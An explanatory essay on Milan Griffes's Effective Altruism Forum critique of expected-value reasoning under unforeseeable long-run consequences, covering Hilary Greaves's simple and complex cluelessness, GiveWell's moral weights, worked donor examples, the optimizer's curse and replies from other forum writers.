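# Milan Griffes on explicit probabilities and expected value in effective altruism

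## Griffes and the problem of unforeseeable consequences

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Its members often have to choose between projects with uncertain results, and many do so using explicit probabilities. They estimate the probability of each result, multiply it by a number for how good the result would be, and back the project with the highest total. Milan Griffes, a former research analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, disputed this method in four posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, between November 2017 and February 2018. He argued that nobody can foresee most consequences of an act, and that a total that leaves them out does not tell us what to do.

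Griffes had left GiveWell to work on causes that few others in EA pursued, such as psychedelics for mental health. In *Milan Griffes on EA blindspots* (2022), Gavin Leech thought that Griffes left partly because of the problem of unforeseeable consequences, since anyone who takes it that seriously will find it hard to be an ordinary analyst. For years afterwards, Griffes criticised the movement from inside, often without success. Readers voted his March 2021 post, *EA capital allocation is an inner ring*, down to −57 points.

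### Expected value and the common unit

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Suppose a donor can fund one of two health programmes that cost the same. The first is certain to prevent 10 deaths. The second has a 20% chance of preventing 100 deaths and an 80% chance of preventing none, so its expected value is 0.2 × 100 = 20 deaths prevented. A donor who maximises expected value would choose the second programme, though it will probably prevent none.

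The sum has to cover every possible outcome, however. If the gamble also has a 5% chance of setting off a conflict in which 500 people die, that adds 0.05 × (−500) = −25, and the total drops from 20 to −5. This unlikely side effect makes the better programme worse than doing nothing, and a donor who never thought of the conflict would have no way of noticing.

Why put numbers on such things at all? GiveWell's answer is that donors make these comparisons anyway. In GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* (2025), the organisation very roughly estimates that $10,000 might double the consumption of about 15 very poor people for a year, correct clubfoot in eight children, or prevent two children from dying of malaria. Whoever picks one of these has ranked all three, at least implicitly. GiveWell prefers to do the ranking in the open, so it converts each effect into a common unit by means of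 "moral weights". In the weights that GiveWell (2025) published, doubling one person's consumption for a year counts as 1, averting a lifetime of disability from clubfoot as 30, and preventing the death of a child between one and four as 127. Multiplied out, the $10,000 buys about 15 units through cash, 240 through clubfoot treatment and 254 through malaria prevention. (The gap between the last two figures means little, given how rough the inputs are.)

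The weights represent how much an outcome is worth. Uncertainty about the facts enters elsewhere in the model, for example in estimates of how much a medicine will reduce malaria deaths or how many children would otherwise have gone without it.

When Griffes began his series, the weights came from the personal values of GiveWell's staff. GiveWell (2017) said that month that it included them because any giving decision depends on such judgements and it wanted to be transparent about its own. In early 2019 GiveWell gave a child's death a weight of 48 units, which it raised to 100 after a survey of about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya. In 2025 it still described its approach as unsatisfactory and without a clear rationale.

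### The consequences that nobody counts

In *What consequences?*, the November 2017 post that opened the series, Griffes worried about the effects that never receive a weight. He did not dispute the weights given to other effects.

Griffes sorted the consequences of an act by when they occur and whom they affect. Proximate consequences come soon and affect the people the act was meant for, as when a child sleeps under a bednet and does not catch malaria. Indirect consequences also come soon but affect other people, such as a local trader who can no longer sell nets because free ones have arrived from abroad. Long-run consequences come much later and may affect anyone. Proximate effects are fairly easy to observe and measure, and indirect ones are harder. Griffes wrote that long-run effects are impossible to measure, so people can at best estimate them.

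According to Griffes, EA concentrates on the two ends of this range. Groups in global health and animal welfare convert proximate effects into a common unit and compare the totals, which he called the "brute-good" approach. Groups that work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential, look almost only at whether humanity survives into the far future. The effects in between get a passing mention or none. Griffes objected that nobody had shown these effects to be small, and he thought they probably make up a substantial part of the impact of most interventions. If so, we may be in a state of cluelessness, in which we have no idea whether the overall effect of an act is better or worse than that of the alternative.

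A charity evaluator can safely ignore the effects it doesn't count if they are negligible, if they cancel each other out, or if on balance they point the same way as the effects it does count. Griffes listed these three assumptions in a footnote, and in his post he argued against the assumption that the effects cancel out. One reader defended something close to the assumption that they are negligible, arguing that a few acts probably account for most of the impact on the far future and the rest hardly matter to it. Griffes agreed, but thought it very hard to tell beforehand which acts those are. The reader was not convinced and suggested comparing an act with the events that historians regard as pivotal and estimating how often similar acts had changed anything.

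Griffes did not answer the assumption that the uncounted effects go in the same direction as the counted ones. The post did include a 2014 defence of it by the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, who considered short-term benefits to human welfare generally a reasonable proxy for long-term ones. Leaving this unanswered is a gap, because if healthier children tend to make countries richer and calmer, the malaria figures are a fair guide even to effects that nobody has measured.

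The charge of neglect also fits GiveWell less well today than Griffes's wording suggests. GiveWell's *Analysis of Harms from Fishing with Insecticide-Treated Nets* (2025) considers whether fishing with bednets leaves fewer nets over beds, reduces fish stocks and puts insecticide in the catch. Most of these are indirect effects in his sense. GiveWell also credits some programmes with raising what children earn much later in life. But none of this covers a country's politics a generation later, which is what his more alarming examples concern.

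His main example was the Against Malaria Foundation, a GiveWell-recommended charity that pays for free bednets. In 2017 it funded its largest distribution up to then, more than 12 million nets in Uganda. Griffes accepted that this was probably a highly cost-effective way to save lives, counting only proximate effects. He then imagined other effects it might have. Saving young children might increase the supply of child soldiers for rebel groups. Millions of foreign nets might disrupt local supply chains and cause resentment of foreign aid. A change in child mortality during a fundamentalist Christian revival might help lock in the revival's values, with bad results later.

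He said he did not think any of these effects likely. He claimed that each has a "non-negligible, unknown probability", and that because there are many of them, we are clueless about the distribution as a whole. He treated animal activism in the same way. He thought the activists who staged a "die-in" at a San Francisco Chipotle in 2013 probably made customers more aware of farm animals, but may also have given their movement a reputation for being dangerous.

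Griffes's caution about how likely these effects are does not defeat his argument, because an unlikely effect can still determine the result of an expected value calculation, as the 5% conflict showed. But one can just as easily imagine good effects, such as 12 million free nets earning goodwill, or parents who bury fewer children having less reason to support a rebellion. If every imagined harm is matched by an equal benefit, the total does not change. Griffes needed a reason to think that the harms and benefits do not cancel out, and he relied on a philosopher to supply it.

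### Simple and complex cluelessness

Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), starts with a small act, helping an old lady across the road. The act delays both people by a few seconds, and they in turn delay others. Some of those others will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds is enough to change which child they conceive. Everything that child does, and everything that follows from it, is then among the effects of the act.

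Greaves shows that these effects do not even out over the centuries. In the simplest model, each effect adds or subtracts one unit of value with equal probability, like a walker who tosses a coin before every step to decide between left and right. The walker's average distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps, and after 10,000 steps it is about 80. The effects of helping the old lady will almost certainly add up to something far larger than the help itself, for good or ill. So nobody is entitled to a credence (a degree of belief, expressed as a probability) much above 50% about which of two acts will in fact turn out better.

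An act's expected value, unlike its actual value, depends on what the person has reason to believe. Suppose there are two acts, A₁ and A₂, and two remote outcomes, E₁ and E₂. A₁ might lead to E₁ and A₂ to E₂, or the other way round. If there is no evidence for one pairing over the other, a reasonable person gives both the same probability p. One pairing then contributes p × (V(E₁) − V(E₂)) to the advantage of A₁ over A₂, where V is the value of an outcome, and the reverse pairing contributes p × (V(E₂) − V(E₁)). These contributions sum to zero. For example, helping the old lady might bring about a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but it is equally plausible that leaving her at the kerb would. Such effects cancel in the expected values even though the real effects will not, so the foreseeable effects can settle the choice. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

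Her argument needs some version of the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when the evidence does not favour any of them. The philosopher James Lenman, who had raised the cluelessness worry in 2000, rejected that rule, as many others do, because it gives contradictory answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. Someone who knows only that a book's cover is a single colour could put the chance of red at one half (red or not red) or at one in however many colours there are. Greaves grants that the unrestricted rule fails. She replies that nobody can abandon it entirely, since the statistics of medical trials depend on something like it, and that it plainly works in the old lady's case. She admits that she cannot say exactly which restricted version is right.

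Complex cluelessness arises when there are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act would tend to be substantially better, other reasons to think the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves's own example is again the Against Malaria Foundation. The standard calculation counts the deaths of children under five that bednets prevent. But a child who survives adds one person to the population for perhaps 60 years and may have children, while falling child mortality also changes how many children other people have. If the net result is a larger population, there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad, and the effect could outweigh the direct benefit to the child.

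Nothing here comes in mirror-image pairs. The case for saying that the world has too many people is no reflection of the case for saying that it has too few; each depends on different evidence. Nor does any sensible rule tell people to go fifty-fifty whenever the arguments are inconclusive. (Greaves explores the idea that a person in this position should hold a whole set of probability functions, a "representor", in place of a single credence.)

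Griffes's child soldiers example is closer to this than it may seem. Withholding bednets would not give rebels more recruits by the same mechanism, so the example has no exact mirror image. The opposing argument is a different one, for instance that disease and poverty contribute to rebellion. The Uganda case can therefore count as complex if someone gives reasons to expect such effects. Greaves points to research on how child deaths affect fertility, while Griffes mostly just names the possibilities.

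### Baby Hitler

His other well-known example is weaker. An Austrian physician in the 1890s is called to treat a sick infant, Adolf Hitler. The doctor should clearly save the child if only the proximate effects count, but perhaps not if all the later consequences do, although Griffes added that Nazism might have arisen in Germany without Hitler. He anticipated the objection that no doctor could have known any of this, and replied that this illustrates the problem, because the doctor was clueless about which action would be best.

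A commenter objected that the example undermined Griffes's argument. The baby might have become a dictator, but it might equally have become a great scientist, so a doctor with no reason to expect one more than the other can let the two possibilities cancel out and treat the patient. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. *Cluelessness*, an article by the EA careers organisation 80,000 Hours, dismisses the "next Hitler" worry on similar grounds, arguing that the chance is tiny and that the child might equally be the next Norman Borlaug, whom it credits with saving hundreds of millions of lives.

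Griffes replied that he was "fuzzy" on the distinction, and pointed out that Greaves herself calls her talk of reasons and systematic tendencies less precise than one would like. He suggested that the distinction might depend on symmetry. Cluelessness would be simple when for every consequence we imagine there is an equal and opposite one that feels about as likely, and complex when there is not. But he found this test "unsatisfyingly subjective". It depends on how likely each consequence feels to the person judging, and on whether that person thinks of the opposite consequence at all.

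He had a point, since Greaves too relies on what is "intuitively clear". But some cases can be clear even when the boundary is vague, and another commenter pointed out that Griffes had the wrong symmetry in mind. Greaves compares the same outcome under both choices, rather than matching good outcomes with bad ones. Her symmetry is that some remote consequence C is equally probable whether one acts or refrains, P(C|A) = P(C|~A), so applying it does not require imagining an opposite consequence.

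By this stricter test, the doctor's case is not perfectly simple either. An infant who dies cannot become a dictator or a scientist, so treatment makes both outcomes a little more probable. Balancing Hitler against Borlaug means guessing that one more ordinary person does the rest of the world at least roughly as much good as harm, which is Greaves's population question again. Griffes could have made this point, but he instead told the commenter that he was convinced by Greaves's arguments against Lenman, which are the arguments for treating simple cluelessness as harmless. Once he had accepted them, he had little reason to treat baby Hitler as a special danger, and his case had to rest on examples like the bednets.

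Another reader wrote that killing a random baby on the off chance that it becomes a dictator is a bad idea, and that anyone who doubts this can do the maths. Griffes agreed that killing the baby would be harmful, but he did not see how anyone could arrive at a believable figure for the long-run harm of a totalitarian dictatorship, or for the harm of a society that accepts infanticide.

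## Why Griffes thinks a best guess is not enough

In the second post of his series, in December 2017, Griffes considered a common reply to these worries, "just take the expected value". On this view, cluelessness is uncertainty about the facts, and expected value is the standard way to handle that, so people should make their best guesses and pick the option with the highest expected value. Griffes agreed that cluelessness is a kind of factual uncertainty, and he thought the advice made sense in the abstract. But he objected that in real cases it is unclear which numbers to use and how much to believe them.

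### Small worlds

Griffes began by claiming that probabilities can be formally assigned only when someone has mapped the full "sample space", the list of everything that could happen. For a die, that list has six outcomes, but nobody has a complete list of the possible effects of 12 million bednets.

Taken literally, this is too strong. Anyone can complete a list by adding "something else" and giving it a probability of, say, 30%. But calculating an expected value also requires a figure for how good or bad "something else" would be, and nobody can supply that. This weaker claim is enough for Griffes's purposes.

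For support, Griffes cited Leonard Savage, the statistician who worked out much of the theory behind expected value with subjective probabilities. Savage thought his theory applied only in "small worlds". Binmore (2017) explains why in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*. Savage's axioms require a person's choices to be consistent with one another, and gut feelings seldom are. So the person has to work out what she would believe after each piece of news she might receive, look for contradictions, and revise her feelings until none remain. Savage himself changed his answers to a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais when he learned that they were inconsistent. A person can go through all the possible news in advance only in a small world, and Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use the theory anywhere else. Binmore thinks science is clearly too large a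 world, since nobody would say that Newton should have considered whether a photon might be in two places at once.

Binmore also points out that the axioms don't require beliefs to be accurate. A roulette player who bets consistently on a lucky feeling satisfies the axioms as well as one who knows the odds. This supports Griffes more than the point about lists does, because he doubts whether best guesses have anything to do with how the world will turn out.

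Savage only partly supports Griffes, though. He admitted that he could not say what makes a world small enough, and left it to judgement and experience. Someone who cares only about malaria deaths over the next few years might reasonably treat a bednet programme as a small world. Savage also guessed that it would be a "blind alley" to allow that some pairs of acts cannot be ranked, as Griffes's next step does.

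### Several probabilities at once

That step is the representor, which Griffes took from Greaves. She reasons that when the evidence does not favour one set of probabilities over the others, a rational person should stay neutral and keep them all.

Griffes paraphrased this as "real-world agents don't assign precise probabilities to outcomes", which describes what people do. Greaves was suggesting that people who assign precise probabilities make a mistake when their evidence is too thin to support a single number. Plenty of people do assign them, and one commenter told Griffes that he did so himself. Greaves was also more tentative than Griffes. She allowed that a sceptic may be right to say that each of us should simply settle on a credence and get on with it.

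In an invented example, a donor can pay for a clinic that will certainly prevent 10 deaths, or for a campaign to change a country's vaccination policy. The campaign will prevent 200 deaths if it succeeds and none if it fails, so its expected value is 200 × p deaths prevented, where p is the probability of success. The two options have equal expected value when p is 5%. Similar campaigns have succeeded about once in a hundred attempts, but a colleague who knows the health ministry well puts the chance at 15%. The donor sees no good reason to dismiss either figure, or any figure in between.

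| Probability of success | Expected deaths prevented by the campaign | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | Clinic |
| 3.9% | 7.8 | Clinic |
| 5% | 10 | Neither |
| 8% | 16 | Campaign |
| 15% | 30 | Campaign |

Griffes concluded that a person in this position cannot use a straightforward expected value calculation. More exactly, she can do one calculation for each probability in her range, but the results conflict. If her range had been 6% to 15%, every result would have supported the campaign, and her uncertainty about the number would not have mattered. So the argument applies only when the break-even point lies inside the plausible range. Griffes did not state this condition, but rare and very bad side effects easily meet it. The health programme described earlier, which might set off a conflict, becomes worse than doing nothing once the chance of conflict passes 4%, and no one could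 say with any confidence whether that chance is 3% or 5%.

Greaves considers several rules for choosing with a representor, including two that don't help the donor choose between the clinic and the campaign. A liberal rule permits an act unless some other act has higher expected value under every probability function in the set, so she may fund either project. A restrictive rule permits an act only if no other act has higher expected value under any of the functions, so she may not fund either.

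### Where the number comes from

In practice, most people in the donor's position arrive at a single figure. Griffes advised his readers to ask them, "how did you arrive at that number?" He expected answers such as "it seems about right" or "I would be surprised if it were higher", and he took these to show that people cannot see how they reach their estimates.

Griffes drew two conclusions about what he called the believability of an estimate, meaning how much it deserves trust given how it was produced. One is that a probability is suspect if it does not come from a clear model of the world. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain can point to a model of the atmosphere and a record of past forecasts. Someone who gives a 70% chance that bednets will make Uganda more stable has nothing comparable. Griffes credited this point to Jesse Clifton, who had commented on his drafts. Clifton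 wrote under the post that he wanted probabilities to come from models with a record of correct predictions.

The other conclusion is about combining several estimates into one. Griffes wrote in a footnote that this is a problem even if every estimate comes from a clear model. The invented example supports his point. The ordinary average of 1% and 15% is 8%, which favours the campaign. Their geometric mean, which is the square root of their product and a common way of averaging probabilities, is about 3.9%, which favours the clinic. Where the money goes therefore depends on which average the donor uses, and a donor who says "8%, I suppose" has probably not thought about that choice.

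Other writers tend to call this kind of worry false precision, meaning that someone states a number more exactly than the evidence allows. Griffes's objection is broader, because rounding 8.3% to "about 10%" removes the false precision, but if the 8.3% was a hunch, so is the 10%. The ends of a range can be hunches too. When a commenter asked what he meant by believability, Griffes answered that people seem to judge estimates by how accurately they predict the future. He admitted that this accuracy is very hard to check when the effects take decades. He also conceded that estimates based on observed frequencies have the same problem, so predictive accuracy gives no reason to prefer them to subjective ones.

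### Crucial considerations and the 30-year horizon

If best guesses are poor because people know too little, the natural remedy is to learn more. Griffes examined this remedy eight days later in *How tractable is cluelessness?* (2017), asking how much a person needs to know before acting and whether anyone can learn that much.

Griffes's standard for knowing enough was to have found every crucial consideration, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a fact or argument that would overturn a decision if it were known. Missing a crucial consideration could mean that the whole project does harm, while missing a lesser one means at worst a small correction later. Griffes had given a possible example in his first post. Public work on cooling the planet by spraying sulphates into the stratosphere might lead to international agreements that make the technology safer. It might also bring the idea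 to the attention of a government willing to try it alone, since spraying would cost only tens of billions of dollars. That risk might reverse a decision to fund the work that was based only on the agreements.

Griffes thought that careful investigation could often uncover the crucial considerations among an act's indirect effects, which occur soon after it. He was much less hopeful about long-run effects, because forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach. He thought it unlikely that anyone would soon be able to make believable predictions of effects more than 30 years away. He gave no source for the 30-year figure, and his own question about how people arrive at their numbers applies to it. A single horizon is also too crude, because some things can be predicted much further ahead. For example, an extinct species will still be extinct in 10,000 years. But it is hard to name anyone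 who can predict how a bednet programme will affect Ugandan politics in 2060, and his argument needs little more than this kind of uncertainty.

Most decisions have effects beyond the horizon, so people can seldom be sure that no crucial consideration lies there. Griffes concluded that they should follow an "ethical precautionary principle" and act as if there were always an unknown crucial consideration that would strongly affect their decision. He reasoned that the future is so vast that even a small probability of such a consideration should make us hesitate. This is an odd argument for him to make, because it sets a small, unmeasured probability against an enormous value, much as the people he was criticising do.

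He denied that the principle leads to paralysis. People are already in the middle of events, and putting all their resources into analysis is also a decision with unknown long-run effects. He took the principle to mean that they should focus on some kinds of work and avoid others.

One reader thought something closer to paralysis might be right. The reader wrote that founding a huge company or radically changing government policy probably has large long-term effects, while cooking a fried egg probably doesn't. If nobody can tell whether large effects will be good, people could try to make fewer highly consequential decisions. The reader imagined a world of islands with no travel between them, where the harm from any one act would be confined to a single island.

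Greaves's account of how small delays affect conceptions is a reason to doubt the egg example, since eating breakfast can change who is born as easily as helping an old lady across the road. But those effects cancel in expectation, so the reader's distinction still holds if it is limited to acts with some foreseeable tendency to change the world. The proposal then follows from Griffes's premises at least as naturally as his own does. It has an obvious drawback, because preventing a war is also a highly consequential act. The reader noticed that it would make effective altruism very different from what it is now, and different from what Griffes went on to recommend.

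Another reader took the principle to be a rule against interfering and thought it was biased towards the status quo. Suppose some quantity in the world is rising and a person could stop the rise for free. Under the principle, they should leave it alone. If the quantity were steady and they could make it rise for free, they should also leave it alone, so whether the rise is acceptable depends on whether it has already begun. The reader saw two good reasons to hold back. Real actions usually have costs, and a person may do something irreversible when more thought could have shown whether it was wise. But the second reason assumes that more thought will help. If the current guess is as good as it will ever be, one might as well act on it.

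This is a serious difficulty for Griffes, who believed that we mostly cannot resolve our cluelessness about the long run. He could answer that he never told anyone to leave things alone. But then it is hard to see what the principle implies they should do, since a consideration whose content nobody knows could just as easily favor an act as count against it.

### Steering the ship

Griffes gave his positive advice in *Doing good while clueless*, the last post of the series, in February 2018. It takes for granted that the far future matters a great deal, and it starts from an analogy. A spacecraft is looking for a star system to settle. The candidates are all very far away, the travellers have no complete map, and they know little about the space in between. They cannot plan the whole route, but they can become better at steering. Griffes divided this "steering capacity" into five attributes:

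- **Intent:** a clear idea of what they are looking for.
- **Coordination:** the ability to agree on where to go.
- **Wisdom:** the discernment to recognise good destinations and real threats.
- **Capability:** a ship powerful enough to get there.
- **Predictive power:** the ability to see obstacles early enough to avoid them.

He argued that civilisation is in much the same position. Since nobody can foresee most future problems, he thought people should favour work whose main known effect is to leave later generations better able to deal with them.

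He named five kinds of work that do this. People can study what matters morally, such as how to compare the lives of humans and animals. They can improve governance by reforming existing institutions or trying new ones such as futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to use betting markets to choose policies. They can get better at forecasting, as the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project set out to do. They can reduce existential risk, which Griffes compared to avoiding large obstacles ahead. And they can increase the number of capable people with good intentions. He included training in reasoning in this last kind, along with psychedelics, which he thought might improve the intentions of capable people who had not reflected much on what matters. He guessed that moral understanding and forecasting came first, but called this a very weakly held view and warned that the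 whole scheme very probably contained errors.

Global health and animal welfare dropped in priority, unless someone could show that they improve steering. Bednets might qualify by making countries more stable. Animals cannot help to steer, so helping them would have to improve steering by widening people's moral concern. Griffes had said that nobody could compare such knock-on effects with confidence, but he seems to have become more confident about them since then. In a later comment, collected in *All of Milan Griffes's Comments + Replies*, he judged the good knock-on effects of funding animal welfare "likely far greater" than those of funding global health.

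He also recommended a portfolio, in which people simultaneously pursue many different ideas about how to do good, so long as each can be reversed. Reversibility helps with mistakes that show up quickly, but it gives less protection against the ones Griffes feared most, because nobody can undo a harm that appears in 60 years. One commenter disputed the portfolio as well. Griffes had likened it to hits-based giving, which backs many projects in the expectation that most will fail, but the commenter replied that hits-based giving requires only a willingness to take risks. The commenter suggested that a better reason to spread money around would be that success needs some minimum of every attribute, so a great deal of one cannot make up for the lack of another.

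### Could better steering do harm?

Another commenter saw a deeper problem. If an undiscovered consideration may always reverse our conclusions, it may also reverse the conclusion that a given project makes future people wiser. The commenter suggested that we need to be "somewhat clueful already" before we can start becoming more so.

Jim Buhler (2025) presses this objection further in *Quick takeaways from Griffes’ Doing good while clueless*. Griffes assumes that the travellers' map is incomplete. Buhler asks why we should think there is a map at all, or that anyone could draw one beyond a certain point. If nobody can tell where the ship is heading, it is not clear that a well-intentioned crew helps. Good intentions might even make things worse for reasons nobody has thought of.

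Buhler did not give an example, but a more capable and better coordinated civilisation could, for instance, also be better at farming animals in enormous numbers or at making a mistaken ideology permanent. Griffes himself worried in his first post that bednets might help lock in bad values. He could reply that intent and wisdom are on his list to prevent this. It does seem more likely than not that wiser people make better choices, but that is a best guess about the far future with no clear model behind it, and by his own standard it is not very believable.

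In September 2025, Griffes replied and asked which alternatives Buhler preferred. Buhler answered that he knew of none that escaped the problem. He thought the best candidate was making sure the ship is not destroyed, but he had seen no convincing argument that even this is good in the long run. He said better prediction might turn out badly too. Griffes then asked how Buhler decided what to do with his own time. Buhler said he was looking for some other guide to action for cases where ordinary reasoning about consequences gives no answer. He also worked on reducing animal suffering in the short term, because he suspected this would be good under most plausible guides. He added that cluelessness can be a problem even there, citing the effects of fishing.

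Griffes's questions do not refute Buhler, because having to do something does not give anyone good grounds for thinking that what they do is best for the world. But the answers show that people who share the premise can reach different priorities. Buhler settled on short-term animal suffering, which Griffes had moved down his list because he saw no effect on steering. Buhler's search for another guide to action also looks a lot like the first of Griffes's five kinds of work, the study of what matters.

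A contributor to the same forum has since partly defended Griffes's approach in *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* (2026). The contributor doubts that cluelessness can be so complete that even basic learning is unjustified. The argument appeals to instrumental convergence, the idea that certain means, such as knowledge and resources, are useful for almost any goal. It works best for people who will keep what they gain and use it for their own ends, for example by saving money or doing research. It helps less with reforming a government, because people with quite different goals will run that government later.

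## The case for using explicit probabilities anyway

Griffes's second post started a long argument in the comments, mostly with readers who thought he had misunderstood what a probability is. One was surprised by his conclusion that expected value does not answer the worry about cluelessness. This reader agreed that people can only approximate an expected value and that their approximations are messy and opaque, but said the same is true of human reasoning in general. Another asked whether Griffes distrusted every claim based on intuition, or only those with a percentage attached.

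### What it means to doubt a number

The reader who asked about intuition was defending subjective Bayesianism, which treats a probability as a degree of belief that a person revises by a fixed rule as evidence arrives. On this view, it makes little sense to call an estimate unbelievable, because the estimate is what the person believes. A person with several estimates can still combine them by weighting each by the probability that it is correct and taking the average.

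The donor choosing between the clinic and the vaccination campaign could do this by giving weight w to her colleague's figure of 15% and the rest to the past success rate of 1%. Her credence is then 15% × w + 1% × (1 − w), which reaches the break-even point of 5% when w is 2/7, or about 29%. Above that, she should fund the campaign. This helps somewhat, because she may know how often her colleague has been right about the health ministry. If she doesn't, the weight is as much a hunch as "8%, I suppose" was.

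Another reader told Griffes that he was partway to reinventing Bayesian model uncertainty, a standard set of statistical methods, but could not remember the jargon or give an example. Griffes replied that this lowered his "credence of that claim". Someone who had gone through expected value calculations with other people complained that the results often depended heavily on a few inputs and that people rarely noticed. This reader mentioned studies of intelligence analysts in which key assumptions turned out wrong 25% of the time. If such errors are independent, four assumptions will all hold only about 32% of the time. The reader who had brought up Bayesian methods answered that this is a weakness in how people build models, not in expected value.

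Jesse Clifton did not see how the theory could distinguish between two Bayesians who hold the same probability when only one has a good model behind it. The Bayesian replied with an example in which two people each put the chance that Pepsi's shares will beat the market next month at 50%. One knows nothing about the company. The other has spent a week talking to its staff and studying information that other investors lack, and has found as much good news as bad. Then an insider tells each of them why the company is better than other investors think. The ignorant person moves to 55%, while the well-informed one moves to 51% or not at all. Both started at 50% and reasoned perfectly, but the well-informed person's credence was more resilient, meaning that they would expect further information to move it less.

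Clifton objected that the example only showed that one person had a narrower spread of expectations about the share price, which does not prove that the person's evidence was good. He did not know whether to trust "the procedures that generated P to track reality", where P stands for a person's whole set of probabilities. The Bayesian found this nonsensical, since P just is the person's credence. Clifton replied that many people do ask whether they should trust their credences. They take calibration training, which teaches them to be right about 70% of the time when they say 70%, and they compare Brier scores, which measure the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes.

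Clifton made the better argument, and Griffes agreed with him. Someone who has consulted a hundred astrologers about Pepsi has a very resilient credence, because the next astrologer will hardly change it, but the credence is still worthless. Griffes also conceded, though, that observed frequencies don't make long-run estimates any easier to check. The same must be true of judgements without numbers. Being hard to trust is a reason to drop a number only if something else would do better.

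### Numbers against unstated judgement

Michael Aird, writing as MichaelA (2020), made the fullest attempt at that comparison in *Potential downsides of using explicit probabilities*. Aird thinks EA is right to use explicit probabilities more than the general public does. He went through seven drawbacks of using them and asked whether people who avoid numbers do any better.

Using explicit probabilities is sometimes clearly worth the time. GiveWell's researchers spend hundreds of hours a year on cost-effectiveness analysis, which Aird considers worthwhile for an organisation that directs tens of millions of dollars. It would be silly to spend that long choosing headphones.

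A model can also leave out things a person knows but can't put into words. Aird retells a true story from the psychologist Gary Klein about a fire crew fighting what seemed to be an ordinary kitchen fire. Their lieutenant felt uneasy and ordered everyone out, and moments later the living room floor collapsed. The fire was in a basement nobody knew about. The lieutenant credited extrasensory perception, but when questioned he recalled that the room had been too hot and too quiet for a kitchen fire. A model that multiplied a score for heat by a score for how badly the house was built would have left out the quiet.

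Klein and Daniel Kahneman, another psychologist, found that such intuition is reliable only when the environment contains stable links between cues and outcomes and the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Fighting kitchen fires meets both conditions, but predicting the effect of bednets on Ugandan politics in 2060 meets neither, so gut feeling loses its main advantage over numbers in the cases that worried Griffes.

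The charge of overconfidence is harder to settle. Chris Smith, a critic whom Aird quotes at length, wrote that people, including effective altruists, trust methods that look mathematical more than they should. Daniela Waldhorn, who studied whether invertebrates are conscious, feared that numerical estimates would make people underestimate the need for more research. Aird replies that people can also use numbers to show how unsure they are. They can give a range, or run a sensitivity analysis, which recalculates the result with different plausible inputs, as the table for the vaccination campaign did. People who rely on intuition can be overconfident too, without written estimates that would reveal it.

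Explicit probabilities also let the donor estimate what more research is worth. Suppose she thinks the campaign's true chance of success is equally likely to be 1% or 15%. Her credence is 8%, so without further research she funds the campaign and expects to prevent 16 deaths. If a study could show which figure is right, half the time she would fund the campaign and expect to prevent 30 deaths, and half the time she would switch to the clinic and prevent 10, for an average of 20. The study is therefore worth up to four deaths prevented. Waldhorn could object that the even split between 1% and 15% is itself a guess, but someone who only feels that "more research would be good" has no way to decide when to stop.

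Unquantified judgement has its clearest advantage in avoiding anchoring, the tendency to fix on the first figure one hears. Jason Schukraft of the research group Rethink Priorities declined to publish "sentience scores" for invertebrates partly because he thought readers would remember the scores and little else. He also thought that publishing them would make scientists take the group less seriously. Aird guesses that anchoring is worse with numbers than with phrases such as "very likely", even when the numbers come with strong caveats. But the risk of anchoring is mainly a reason not to publish a shaky estimate. Schukraft still wanted researchers in the field to record their own probabilities regularly, so that they could see how their views changed.

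### The optimizer's curse

Smith's main argument concerned the optimizer's curse, the tendency of whichever option looks best to be worse than it looks. Suppose ten programmes would each prevent exactly 10 deaths, and an evaluator's estimates are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 5. The highest of her ten estimates will average about 17.7 deaths prevented, because it is the one with the largest upward error. If the errors were twice as large, it would average about 25.

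Here the curse only leaves her disappointed, since the ten programmes are equally good. It does more damage when some estimates are rougher than others. Suppose an eleventh programme would prevent 12 deaths, and she has measured its effect precisely. It is the best of all, but more than 98% of the time at least one of the rough estimates will exceed 12, and she will fund the wrong programme. Estimates of long-run effects are among the roughest, so ranking by expected value will tend to place programmes that rely on them too high, partly because of this error.

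The usual remedy is to move each estimate towards the average for similar programmes, and to move rougher estimates further. If the average programme prevents 10 deaths, and real differences between programmes are about as large as the errors, an estimate of 18 should come down halfway, to 14. Ozzie Gooen, who commented on Aird's post, thought that such statistical models handle the curse quite well. Aird was less sure, and quoted Smith's earlier argument that they suit organisations with plenty of data on their past predictions and results. Most charitable projects have no such record, so the size of the correction is also a guess.

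Smith granted that people who don't use numbers often fall prey to the optimizer's curse too. Someone who thinks that a problem is huge, that a group working on it needs little money, and that it has some small chance of success is also ranking options by a rough expected value. He suspected that people who think informally suffer less from the curse when they look at an opportunity from several angles. Aird replied that building several models with different assumptions can give the same protection. In late 2020, Smith commented on Aird's post that gut feeling or expert advice might work better in some situations, whether or not it approximates any mathematical ideal. Aird saw no conflict, because a Bayesian can treat both gut feeling and expert advice as evidence.

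Aird concluded that probabilities range from more to less trustworthy, with no point at which people stop having them. This is more plausible than Griffes's claim that a probability needs a complete list of outcomes. But ranges, sensitivity analyses and corrections work on the effects that somebody has put into the model, so they do little about effects that nobody has thought of.

### Resilience instead of rounding

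People who are unsure of a number often state it vaguely. Gregory Lewis, a doctor and regular contributor to the forum, argued in July 2020 that this is a mistake. Someone whose best guess is 0.37 should not replace it with "roughly 0.4" or "fairly unlikely", because that loses information. He recommended giving the number along with its resilience, for instance by adding that an hour's more thought would probably move it up or down by a factor of two. The two people in the Pepsi example could then both say 50% without misleading anyone.

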